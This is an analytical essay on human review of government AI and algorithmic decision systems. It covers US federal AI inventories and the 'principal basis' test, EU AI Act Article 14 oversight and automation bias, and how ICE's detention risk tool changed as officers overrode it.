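Federal agencies publish an annual list of their AI uses, and OMB combines the lists. The 2025 edition came out in April 2026 and contains 3,611 uses from 41 agencies, nearly 70 percent more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The combined list excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Agencies classed 445 of the uses, or 12 percent, as high-impact. They put another 110 in a new category for uses that M-25-21 lists as presumptively high-impact but the agency has judged not to be.

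AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's file, gives these counts by agency:

| Agency | High-impact uses | All reported uses | High-impact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | 367 | 59% |
| Justice | 114 | 314 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 55 | 238 | 23% |
| Energy | 29 | 340 | 9% |
| Social Security Administration | 9 | 33 | 27% |
| National Credit Union Administration | 5 | 6 | 83% |
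| Agriculture | 4 | 162 | 2% |
| Treasury | 4 | 129 | 3% |
| State | 3 | 60 | 5% |
| Health and Human Services | 2 | 447 | 0.4% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 2 | 29 | 7% |
| NASA | 1 | 425 | 0.2% |

The rows add up to 443, two short of the total. Nearly half of the high-impact uses belong to the VA. Its examples in Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* include a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for call centres. Official refusal matters more at Justice, DHS and Social Security, whose staff make decisions about people's liberty or income. DHS alone listed 86 law enforcement uses, and Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the department classed 35 of them as high-impact.

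HHS lists more AI uses than any other agency but only two high-impact ones, neither fully deployed. In FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said this surprised her because effects on human health and safety can make a use high-impact. HHS had placed four uses in the stricter categories in 2024, and none of them appears as high-impact in 2025.

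Wirtschafter also checked whether agencies had used the change of memorandum to remove most uses from the high-impact category. In Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), she matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at Justice, and in more than half of the cases the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Another eight uses gained the label. These figures show no large-scale removal, although matching by name misses any system that an agency renamed between the two years.

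### How a reviewer can remove the duty to review

One of the 110 uses that agencies judged not to be high-impact is Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), a tool Palantir supplies to ICE. A language model reads documents such as warrants and criminal records, extracts addresses and adds them to leads. Officers then choose which leads to act on.

M-25-21 presumes that a tool of this kind is high-impact, so ICE had to show that its output was not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. ICE gave two reasons in DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*. It said that the tool only produces address data and that "ERO officers review and validate the AI-driven outputs before determining actions." (ERO, or Enforcement and Removal Operations, is the part of ICE that arrests and deports people.) Once an official has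 recorded such a conclusion, M-25-21 no longer requires ICE to train the officers in the tool's weaknesses, monitor its mistakes, build in a fail-safe or offer an appeal, though ICE can still do so voluntarily. Nobody has to find out whether officers really check the addresses, even though ICE relied partly on those checks to avoid the safeguards.

ICE's first reason is the better one. An officer can easily check an extracted address against the warrant it came from, which is much simpler than second-guessing a risk score. But if nobody checks and the model has extracted an address from ten years ago, officers may turn up at a stranger's home.

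Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot avoid that classification just by appointing a reviewer. But the agency must still say whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, and the obvious way to do that is to describe what the reviewer does.

CBP, by contrast, classed a similar tool as high-impact. The software searches social media for information about travellers, and officers check the results by hand. CBP chose this classification even though it wrote in DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* that the output is "not used as the sole basis" for any decision. Wirtschafter found that the two agencies differed in this way more generally, although both belong to DHS. CBP's reading fits the memorandum better, because the test is whether the output is *a* principal basis, and a decision can have several. An officer who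 turns a traveller away because of a social media post, an odd itinerary and a poor interview has relied on all three.

The stricter label did not immediately help CBP's officers much, though. The tool had been operating since January 2025, but CBP's entry still listed operator training as in progress and a fail-safe as "not applicable". CBP did report an appeals process.

Wirtschafter found that two offices in the Justice Department had apparently both listed PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has been used in deciding who is eligible for early release, but only one office called it high-impact. Agencies' procedures for judging risk also vary. Transportation sends cases to a special committee, Energy has a working group with a checklist, and Labor uses an assessment form. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, accepts that a hospital and a police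 force face different risks, but argues that this does not justify such different procedures for judging them. She adds that some Chief AI Officers have a dedicated staff, while others also hold an unrelated job.

The argument from human review predates the Trump administration's use of it. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* described DHS using it in 2024, under M-24-10, for a CBP system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles at the border. DHS concluded that the system did not affect rights because an agent reviews its output before deciding what to do. Just Security objected that the system exists to start a chain of events that ends with agents detaining people.

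DHS has used the exemption more often since then. In December 2024 it judged that 27 listed uses did not affect rights or safety, and by January 2026 it had judged that 46 were not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Part of the increase reflects growth in the number of active uses, which rose from 158 to 205 over roughly the same period.

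HHS once applied the stricter label to an AI tool even though staff did the final review. It uses the tool, made by Palantir, to check whether border officials have sent the required information about parents separated from their children. The department wrote in an earlier inventory entry, *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information*, that its intake team "does final review", and it classed the tool as safety-impacting in 2024. It has since judged the tool not to be high-impact, reasoning that the AI only extracts key facts from notices.

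### Is the test too narrow?

Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the principal-basis test is "extremely narrow as a definition". Friedler objected that the test makes little technical sense, because high-impact AI usually informs a person who then decides, and it "can be really hard to tell" how much the output influenced the decision. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process at all. Her criticism also applies to M-24-10, which she helped write and which also used the phrase "principal basis".

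Her alternative would be harder to evade, but it would cover many uses of AI. A caseworker may use AI to search a policy manual, translate a letter and tidy the wording of a decision, and all three are part of the process. An agency that had to test and monitor every such tool would have less time for the one that scores claimants for fraud, and might start to treat impact assessments as routine paperwork.

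Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), gives the strongest defence of a narrow test in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, an August 2026 memorandum to agencies. His test depends on what justifies the decision. Suppose an AI tool summarises a job applicant's papers and shows where each fact came from. An official then reads the papers, compares them with the required qualifications and rejects the applicant for lacking a licence. The decision would still be justified without the summary, so the AI was not a principal basis for it.

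Kupor accepts that human oversight does not by itself exempt a use. If officials "in practice ratify AI outputs" without looking at the underlying record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. The same applies if an official rejects someone with a rationale that merely repeats the AI's, or certifies a score that no one can trace to the applicant's answers. By this standard, ICE's statement that officers "review and validate" addresses would not be enough, and ICE would need records showing that officers had opened the warrants.

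But ICE does not have to meet this standard for ELITE. Kupor's memorandum covers hiring, and although OPM consulted OMB in developing it, it gives OPM's opinion and does not bind agencies. The standard also depends on whether officials ratify outputs in practice, which an agency may never learn, because M-25-21 requires monitoring only after the agency has classed the use as high-impact. An agency would catch some of its own mistakes if it followed Kupor's advice to sample for accuracy and used his model form, which commits it to reconsider its decision if an audit shows that the review is not working.

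Agencies also face pressure to save time, since Kupor wants them to adopt AI partly to cut the average time to hire to 80 days. An official who reads every applicant's full file, as his test requires, saves less time with the summary than one who trusts it. The more time a tool saves by replacing that reading, the more likely its output has become a principal basis for the decision.

If a reviewer tells her manager that she has two minutes per file and mostly accepts what the screen shows, she gives him evidence that the agency has misclassified the system. He therefore has little reason to ask how she reviews files, and the public cannot ask her. Anex-Ries complained that HHS's published justifications are only two sentences long, and Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said outsiders cannot double-check them.

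### What the inventory does not record

OMB asks agencies about safeguards only for deployed uses that they have classed as high-impact. Most of the questions are multiple choice. They include whether the agency has tested the system, whether it trains operators regularly, whether there is a fail-safe and whether people can appeal. OMB's list has no field for how many cases a reviewer handles, how long she spends on each, how often she overrides the system or how often she turns out to be right. A system whose reviewers approve everything within ten seconds could therefore have the same entry as one whose reviewers correct it every day.

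Agencies also left many of the existing fields empty. AI Analytics found that they reported an established fail-safe for 37 of the 445 high-impact uses and an established appeals process for 16, and gave no answer about either for 317. These figures overstate the gaps, because the 445 include pilots and systems still in development, for which agencies do not have to answer. Wirtschafter gives a fairer figure by looking only at deployed high-impact uses. She found that more than 85 percent lacked some of the required information, counting safeguards that an agency described as still in progress as missing. She published on 15 April, so she may have missed some late updates.

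The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, has examined related problems. About three years after the first order to compile AI inventories, it reported that most were incomplete or inaccurate. It later found that OMB's guidance does not fully address the privacy risks of AI. Even an accurate inventory with good privacy rules would not show whether reviewers ever disagree with the AI's output. For ELITE and the other 109 uses in its category, agencies do not even have to report whether reviewers have been trained.

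## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: a written power to disregard the machine

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that whoever oversees a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The two US memoranda never state whether a reviewer may reject an AI system's output. The Act binds governments and companies in every member state, and it is harder to withdraw than a memorandum because only the EU's legislators can change it. In July 2026 they postponed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for most government systems that decide about people. Annex III of the Act lists these systems among its high-risk uses, in areas such as public benefits, policing, migration and the courts.

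### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which sets out the current text, begins by requiring the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with a suitable interface. The provider is the company or public body that supplies the system. Under paragraph 2, oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The overseer's job is therefore broader than catching inaccurate outputs. If a system marks an applicant down because of his disability, the overseer has grounds to step in even if the system correctly predicts that he will cost the state money.

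Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the measures into the software or specify measures for the deployer, the body that uses it. To discourage hasty approvals, for example, a provider could make the software hide its score until the official has recorded her own view, or could instruct the office to work in that order.

Under paragraph 4, the overseer, Europe's version of the required reviewer, must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Point (d) also requires that she be able to decide against using the system "in any particular situation", or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under point (e), she must be able to intervene in its operation or halt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

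Point (d) comes closer to official refusal than anything in the US memoranda. It sets no limit on the reviewer's reasons, so she can reject an output for being unlawful as well as for being inaccurate. A benefits reviewer could use it to delay a benefit cut until the office has sent the notice the statute requires. The word "reverse" suggests she can also undo an output that has already taken effect.

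The power, however, applies to one situation at a time. Point (d) does not forbid a reviewer to reject every file because the whole formula is illegal, but doing so would not end the programme.

The stop control in point (e) suits software that runs continuously. If a system suspends benefit payments overnight, an overseer who halts it in the morning prevents further suspensions but doesn't restore the payments already stopped. Article 14 requires the system to halt in a "safe state" but doesn't define the term. For a benefits system, it should probably mean that payments continue. The provider has to give overseers the abilities listed in the article only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it could argue that a tool that scores one file at a time needs no stop button.

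### Who has to let her use it

A provider can meet Article 14 by supplying software with an override button, but the article does not require the agency that buys the software to let anyone press the button. That duty comes from Article 26, which requires deployers such as the agency to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An agency would find it hard to argue that its overseer had the necessary authority if she could override the system only with the director's permission.

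However, Article 26(3) lets the deployer organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. The agency therefore chooses how many overseers to employ, how senior they are and how many cases each one gets. Some organisations may do very little. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that teams asked to document their oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

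Article 26(5) addresses a problem the US memoranda leave open, where a reviewer keeps clearing false fraud flags from the same shelter but cannot stop the model from producing more. It requires a deployer with reason to think that a system may endanger fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions, to suspend its use without undue delay and inform the provider and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The agency makes this decision, so the overseer has to get her findings to someone who can act on them. Once that person has them, the agency may break the law by continuing to use the system.

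Deployers must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them. M-25-21 dropped a similar US duty to notify people of adverse decisions. Police follow a separate directive on what they must disclose.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying someone at a distance by comparing biometric data, such as a face on camera, with a database. The rule does not cover software that only checks whether a traveller matches her own passport. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If one officer accepts a match from a station camera and the only colleague available does not, the police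 cannot stop the person based on that match.

The rule has a weakness even where it applies in full, because it requires confirmations but gives a refusal no effect. If the second officer refused, the agency could ask a third, and the paragraph does not require anyone to record the disagreement.

The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception is reasonable in some cases, such as an urgent search for a kidnapped child when only one trained officer is on duty. But these are also the fields in which a mistaken match can most easily deprive someone of their liberty. The exception does at least depend on a law, so a police chief cannot simply waive the check.

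Article 26(10) gives some protection that does not depend on the two-person rule. When police use remote identification on recorded material to search for a particular suspect, they must request authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding, beforehand or within 48 hours. If refused, they must immediately stop using the system for that search and delete the linked personal data. Police don't need this authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts. They also may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the system's output. A judge who refuses authorisation is in a much stronger position than an overseer because she does not work for the police and her refusal takes effect at once. But she rules on whether the police may run the search, and she might never see the match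 it produces.

### How a system leaves the high-risk class

All these duties depend on the system being high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* allows a provider to treat a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider must show that the system fits at least one of four descriptions:

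- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review";
- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating a file.

The European threshold covers more systems than the "principal basis" test in the US memoranda, because an output can materially influence a decision without being one of its main grounds. Under the Act, an Annex III system is also always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. A US agency can argue that a fraud score only sends a claimant's file to an investigator. A provider in Europe would struggle to make that argument for a system that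 helps decide who keeps a benefit, because scoring a claimant is profiling.

Human review can still help a provider avoid the high-risk label. The law firm Freshfields reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. But the firm says that, under the same guidelines, the kind and degree of human involvement may support an argument that the system does only limited or preparatory work. ICE used similar reasoning for ELITE, its tool for extracting addresses.

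Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that an official can still rely too much on a system that is only meant to support a decision, and that the exemption sets no standard for what she must do or how anyone would verify it. Article 14's duty to guard against automation bias does not apply once the provider has claimed the exemption. No regulator checks the claim before the system goes on the market.

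The provider must document its reasoning, show it to national authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The Commission tried to abolish the registration in 2025, but the legislators refused, as the law firm Cooley explains. But they removed the provider's brief summary of why the system qualifies from the entry. Outsiders can therefore learn that a provider has claimed the exemption, and under which condition, but not its reasoning.

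### When the score is already the decision

Whether a separate European rule applies depends on how much the reviewer contributes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. A government can also pass a law that authorises such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. Article 22 does not require the software to be AI, so it could apply to a fixed formula like the one behind Robodebt, which the AI Act probably would not cover.

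In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it much less certain that an agency can escape the ban by having an official sign each decision. In case C-634/21, a lender had turned down a woman after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produced a score for her. The lender had made the final decision, but the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, and not only preparation for one, if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

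Laux and Ruschemeier take this to mean that a decision can count as automated even when the responsible person has real power to decide otherwise. In their view, an agency could therefore comply fully with Articles 14 and 26(2) and still breach Article 22. An overseer may have an override button, training and a warning about automation bias, but if the office nearly always follows the score, the score may legally count as the decision.

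This gives rubber-stamping a legal consequence that it lacks under M-25-21. The person affected can also raise the point herself, so a challenge does not depend on an overseer being brave enough to object. But Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible for an outsider to show that a human actually made a decision. The judgment also concerned a score that passed between two companies, so its effect on an agency that produces a score and acts on it in the same office is less settled. The GDPR does not cover police work, which has its own directive.

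Article 22 may change. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to move away from the article's general ban. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet, appeared to drop that change. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position in October, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the EU institutions will negotiate next.

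### The dates

Article 14 was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law numbered Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force and postponed the start. Its stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready and that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much.

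| System | Date for compliance |
|---|---|
| New Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already on the market or in use | 2 August 2030 |
| AI in the EU's own large databases, if in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The deadline for existing public systems, 2 August 2030, matters most for official refusal. Cooley lists it as new, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, which prints the old and new wording together, has the same date in both. The legislators changed which systems count as existing. Originally a system had to be on the market or in service before 2 August 2026, and now it has until 2 December 2027. A welfare office that introduced a new scoring system in October 2026 would have had to comply at once under the old wording, but it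 can now wait almost four years unless someone significantly changes the design after the cut-off. The grace period also covers later copies of the same type and model, so an agency could install an old product in 2028 and still have until 2030 to comply.

Official guidance is also late. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification by February 2026, but the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, for consultation. In *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, datalawgy points out that the guidelines are not binding and do not cover how to comply with requirements such as Article 14. The July amendment also requires guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 but sets no date.

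Technical standards could make the article more specific, because a provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to have complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) named two relevant projects then in development: a framework from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and an international draft called ISO/IEC 42105. Fifteen months later, the legislators were still citing delayed standards as a reason for postponement.

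### Does a warning help?

Article 14 seems to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that it requires providers only to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, while the known causes include tiredness, heavy workloads, complicated tasks, poor training and not being accountable for the outcome. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, so it can warn overseers about the bias, but the deployer controls most of the other causes, including workload.

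They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as one of notifying users and just add a paragraph to the manual. In an earlier opinion, the European Parliament had warned that people might trust AI over their own judgment and that putting a human in the loop would not always be a feasible remedy. The Act's final recitals, which explain its purposes, no longer include this warning.

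Awareness of automation bias is only one item on the article's list, and paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective. Laux and Ruschemeier favour a reading under which a provider would have to show that its measures reduce the bias. They also think it plausible that deployers share this duty, since Article 26 requires training and support, although it never mentions the bias. This is a good reading of the text, but no court has yet had reason to adopt it.

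Pushing overseers to disagree with AI may lead them to reject correct outputs. If the law punishes excessive trust in AI but not excessive distrust, providers may design systems that encourage such rejections. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted some human error in order to keep people in control. An asylum seeker would be harmed by such an error if an overseer overturned a correct grant of asylum, so a high override rate is no better a target than a low one.

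### How anyone would check

A provider that breaches Article 14 risks a substantial fine, so regulators need a way to tell good oversight from bad. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, because an overseer who approved a wrong output may just have made a mistake. Experiments could test whether a particular office is prone to it, but re-enacting the work after a complaint would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions, the working conditions and the time stamps in the logs. A log of 200 approvals at four seconds each, for example, would be fairly strong evidence of automation bias.

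The right answer can also be unclear. In a hiring example taken from earlier research, a provider regards its system as fair if it selects women at a rate at least 80 percent of the rate for men. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which fails the provider's test, yet the employer may still judge the process fair. The overseer must apply EU discrimination law, which has relied less on such ratios and more on context, so nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether her decision was right.

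Langer and colleagues compare two ways of testing compliance. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. This is easy to do, but an office can pass every item while its overseers approve everything. The second is to watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they spot bad outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly.

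Such a test might place 20 prepared wrong outputs among 1,000 ordinary ones and count how many the overseer catches. A reviewer who approves everything would catch none. Because the tester knows the answers, this avoids part of the problem in the hiring example. The test cases must not lead to real decisions, and the overseer must not be able to recognise them. Langer and colleagues add that such studies need expert staff, that results from one setting may not carry over to another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them after software updates or staff changes. They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running a practical test when the checklist gives no clear result.

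Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias, so that providers must keep up with it. They call practical testing a possible "gold standard" but doubt that legislators will demand it for every high-risk system. A testing requirement could sensibly start with the systems that can deprive people of income or liberty. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if an organisation writes its justification afterwards.

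Even a good practical test would measure only whether overseers correct errors. A tester can plant a wrong address or a miscalculated income, but it is much harder to test whether an overseer would refuse to apply an unlawful policy that her manager insists on.

### What she still lacks

The Act deals better with authority than with the other four things a reviewer needs in order to refuse. Article 14(4)(d) requires the system to be designed so that a reviewer can reject its output, and Article 26(2) requires the agency to choose a reviewer who has the authority to do so.

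The Act gives the reviewer some of the information she needs. She must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output, but neither article expressly entitles her to see the paper file or her colleagues' overrides, or to talk to the person concerned. The agency keeps logs that could show that the same mistake affects thousands of people, but it does not have to show her those logs.

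Neither article mentions time. "Necessary support" could include a reasonable caseload, and a court that took "effectively" seriously might agree. Until a court does, an agency can point to its freedom to organise its own resources.

Article 14 also gives no protection from reprisal. An overseer whose agency penalises her for rejecting outputs would have to rely on national employment or civil service law. Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, so she has some protection if she tells the authorities that her office forbids overrides, but this does not cover the override itself. A defender of Article 14 could argue that punishing an overseer for using her authority shows that she never had it, which would put the agency in breach of Article 26(2). The agency might then be fined, but she would not necessarily get her job back.

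Except in remote biometric identification, Article 14 does not require the overseer to approve a decision before it takes effect. A provider could design a benefits system in which every suspension takes effect at midnight unless someone has overridden it. The overseer would have all the powers that Article 14(4) lists, but any suspension she had not reviewed by midnight would still go ahead.

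## The US immigration detention tool: officers who could override, and a tool that stopped recommending release

From December 2027, Article 14 will give many European overseers a written power to disregard an AI system's output. Officers at ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, have had a similar power since 2012. Software called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) scores people ICE takes into custody and recommends whether to detain or release them while their immigration cases proceed. A supervisor makes the final decision and may override the recommendation.

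Reformers hoped the tool would reduce detention. Immigration detention is civil, so the government has to justify it by the risk that someone will abscond or endanger others. A standard score was supposed to limit officers to those two grounds. Evans and Koulish (2020) published the scoring rules in *Manipulating Risk* after years of requests to DHS, ICE's parent department, and litigation against it. They say the tool guided 350,000 to 450,000 custody decisions a year.

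### How the score works

The officer first asks about special vulnerabilities, such as serious illness, pregnancy or being the sole carer of a child. The software then checks the person's immigration charges against the laws that make detention mandatory. After that, it gives the person one score for danger to the public and another for flight risk.

The danger score comes mostly from criminal records. In the first version, the charge that brought someone to ICE's attention added two to seven points, depending on its severity. A charge of drunk driving or domestic violence added seven even without a conviction, and so did suspected gang membership. Older convictions counted for less. Up to four points meant low danger, five to eleven meant medium, and anything higher meant high.

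The flight score depends more on the interview, and family and community ties reduce it. Suppose a man has a daughter who is a US citizen (minus two) and lives with her (minus one). He has been at the same address for two years (minus one) and has a valid identity document (minus one). His total of minus five just qualifies as low flight risk. Without the document, he would score minus four and be rated medium. If the charge behind his arrest and one recent conviction are both for minor traffic offences, he has four danger points, the maximum for a low danger rating.

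The software combines the two ratings. For most people who were not subject to mandatory detention, the first version gave these recommendations:

| | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low flight risk** | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond possible |
| **Medium flight risk** | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond possible |
| **High flight risk** | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible |

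A fourth recommendation, detention without bond, was at first only for people with mandatory-detention charges and those who had returned after a removal order. If someone had a vulnerability and no such bar to release, the tool would either recommend release or make no recommendation.

Evans and Koulish asked DHS for the data behind the RCA's weights and received nothing that explained where the weights came from. People wrote all of the RCA's rules and point values, so it is almost certainly not AI under M-24-10 or M-25-21, which exclude software that follows only human-written rules. ICE classed the Hurricane Score, which covered people outside detention, as high-impact AI. The RCA helps decide whether to detain people, yet none of the safeguards in M-25-21 applies to it.

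### Agreeing is easier than disagreeing

The officer who runs the assessment records whether she agrees with it, and a supervisor then decides. The supervisor's screen shows the person's age, citizenship and case status, the two risk levels and the recommendation. He can open the individual factors behind them but does not have to. He must write an explanation only if he disagrees with the recommendation. When the tool leaves the decision to him, he can detain or release without justifying an override.

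Supervisors were formally free to override the tool. Training materials stated that it did not replace their office's own policies on detention and bond, and that they should override it where the two conflicted. DHS also acknowledged that the score left out relevant facts, including how long someone had lived in the country lawfully and whether they might qualify to stay.

An immigration judge can reconsider the detention of someone eligible for release, but only if that person requests a hearing, often without a lawyer, and the wait may be weeks or months. The judge does not see the RCA result. In practice, the supervisor's decision determines whether many people spend the next several weeks in detention.

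### Which way officers disagreed

In its first year, the tool made no recommendation in nearly 20 percent of cases, and officers overrode nearly 22 percent of its decisions, according to a 2015 DHS review described in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. These rates alone do not establish that officers were overriding the tool to protect people from unnecessary detention.

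Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, examined which cases the officers objected to. Their data covered 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm. They defined "dissent" as the objections that officers and supervisors recorded, chiefly supervisors' overrides, and compared how often it occurred for people rated low danger and people rated high danger. If reviewers had mainly been correcting excessive harshness, they should have dissented more often about people rated high danger.

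Officers disagreed with the tool far more often in low-danger cases than in high-danger ones. Under version 2.3, in use around the 2012 election, they disagreed in 32.6 percent of low-danger cases and 17.8 percent of high-danger cases. Under version 6.3, in use before the 2016 election, the rates were 20.3 and 1.7 percent. A chart caption in the paper appears to swap two of these figures, but the gap between the groups widens either way.

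Koulish and Calvo then split each gap in two, with a method economists use to study differences in pay. One part reflects measured differences between the cases and offices, such as flight risk, caseload and the number of days until an election. They call the rest "punitive bias", and it grew from 4.7 to 9.9 percentage points. That term is too strong, because even a fair-minded officer would add to this remainder if she noticed something worrying that the software leaves out. Their measure also does not record what the officer wanted instead. Someone rated low danger may still get a detention recommendation because of flight risk, so an officer who disagrees may be asking for release.

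*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025, Journal of Law and Economics) provides more direct evidence. Before the tool stopped recommending release, officers overrode its release recommendations well over half the time. They almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. By contrast, in one study that Hausman cites, judges setting bail in criminal cases overrode 12 percent of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations.

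Officers therefore often made harsher decisions than the tool recommended. One reason may be that an officer who releases someone who then commits a serious crime is on record as having made the decision, whereas nobody will find out if she detains someone who would have attended every hearing.

Many officers also objected to the policy behind the tool. The Obama administration wanted ICE to concentrate on people with serious criminal records and recent arrivals, and Koulish and Calvo describe the RCA as a "nudge" towards leniency for the rest. In 2012 a group of ICE agents sued, arguing that the administration's directives on whom to pursue required them to break the law. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that they had no standing to sue. The agents saw themselves as refusing unlawful instructions, and an officer who shared their view could act on it by overriding a recommendation to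 release. Anyone who gives officials a power to refuse has to accept that some will use it to be stricter than the law's drafters or the voters intended.

### How the officers' preferences entered the software

ICE treated overrides as a fault in the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA). *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans 2020) reports that ICE judged the tool's effectiveness by how often staff overrode it. In January 2014, ICE headquarters told field offices that it was changing the scoring to bring it closer to the decisions those offices were already making. It hoped for a "decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations".

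The new version lowered the limit for low danger from four points to three. It therefore rated the man with two traffic offences a medium danger and no longer recommended his release, although nothing in his record had changed. It also lowered the threshold for high danger from twelve points to nine. ICE raised the severity it assigned to some offences, including most drug possession, and lowered it for others, such as burglary and petty larceny.

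A larger revision followed in February 2015, after President Obama announced new enforcement priorities under the slogan "felons, not families". It was more lenient about ordinary traffic offences, which no longer raised a person's danger rating. But it replaced most of the family and community ties used to measure flight risk with date of entry. Someone who had arrived after 1 January 2014 could no longer be rated a low flight risk, even with a stable home and close relatives nearby. Evans and Koulish object that supervisors were now seeing enforcement priorities labelled as risk.

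Officers' dissent fell from around 30 percent in the early period to about 4 percent at its lowest. Some officers probably got used to the tool, but its recommendations had also moved closer to their decisions. The later journal version of *The Human Factor* found that the scoring became more punitive after periods with a larger gap between officers' dissent rates in low-risk and high-risk cases.

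Learning from front-line staff is a sensible way to improve software if the staff are right, but ICE had no good way of knowing whether they were. According to Vice's account of the DHS review, the tool did not take into account whether people released on bond went into hiding, or how many detainees later won asylum. Without such data, ICE could measure how often the score and its officers agreed, but could not tell which predicted flight better.

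The officers' standards also shifted while the scoring stayed the same. Under version 6.3, dissent rose from 4 to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached. On 26 September 2016, the union that represents ICE officers endorsed Donald Trump. Koulish and Calvo report that dissent on low-danger cases, which averaged 26 percent in the surrounding weeks, reached 43.5 percent the next day and 53.1 percent the day after. The size of this jump is doubtful because their statistical model puts average dissent on these cases at only 7 percent for the same weeks, and its estimate of the endorsement's effect is barely significant. The rise over several months is more credible, although the mix of cases was changing too.

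### Bond disappears, then release

The 2015 revision also stopped the tool from recommending bond, which lets a detained person pay to be released. The tool last recommended release on 5 June 2017, under President Trump. DHS did not publicly announce either change, and Reuters revealed the second.

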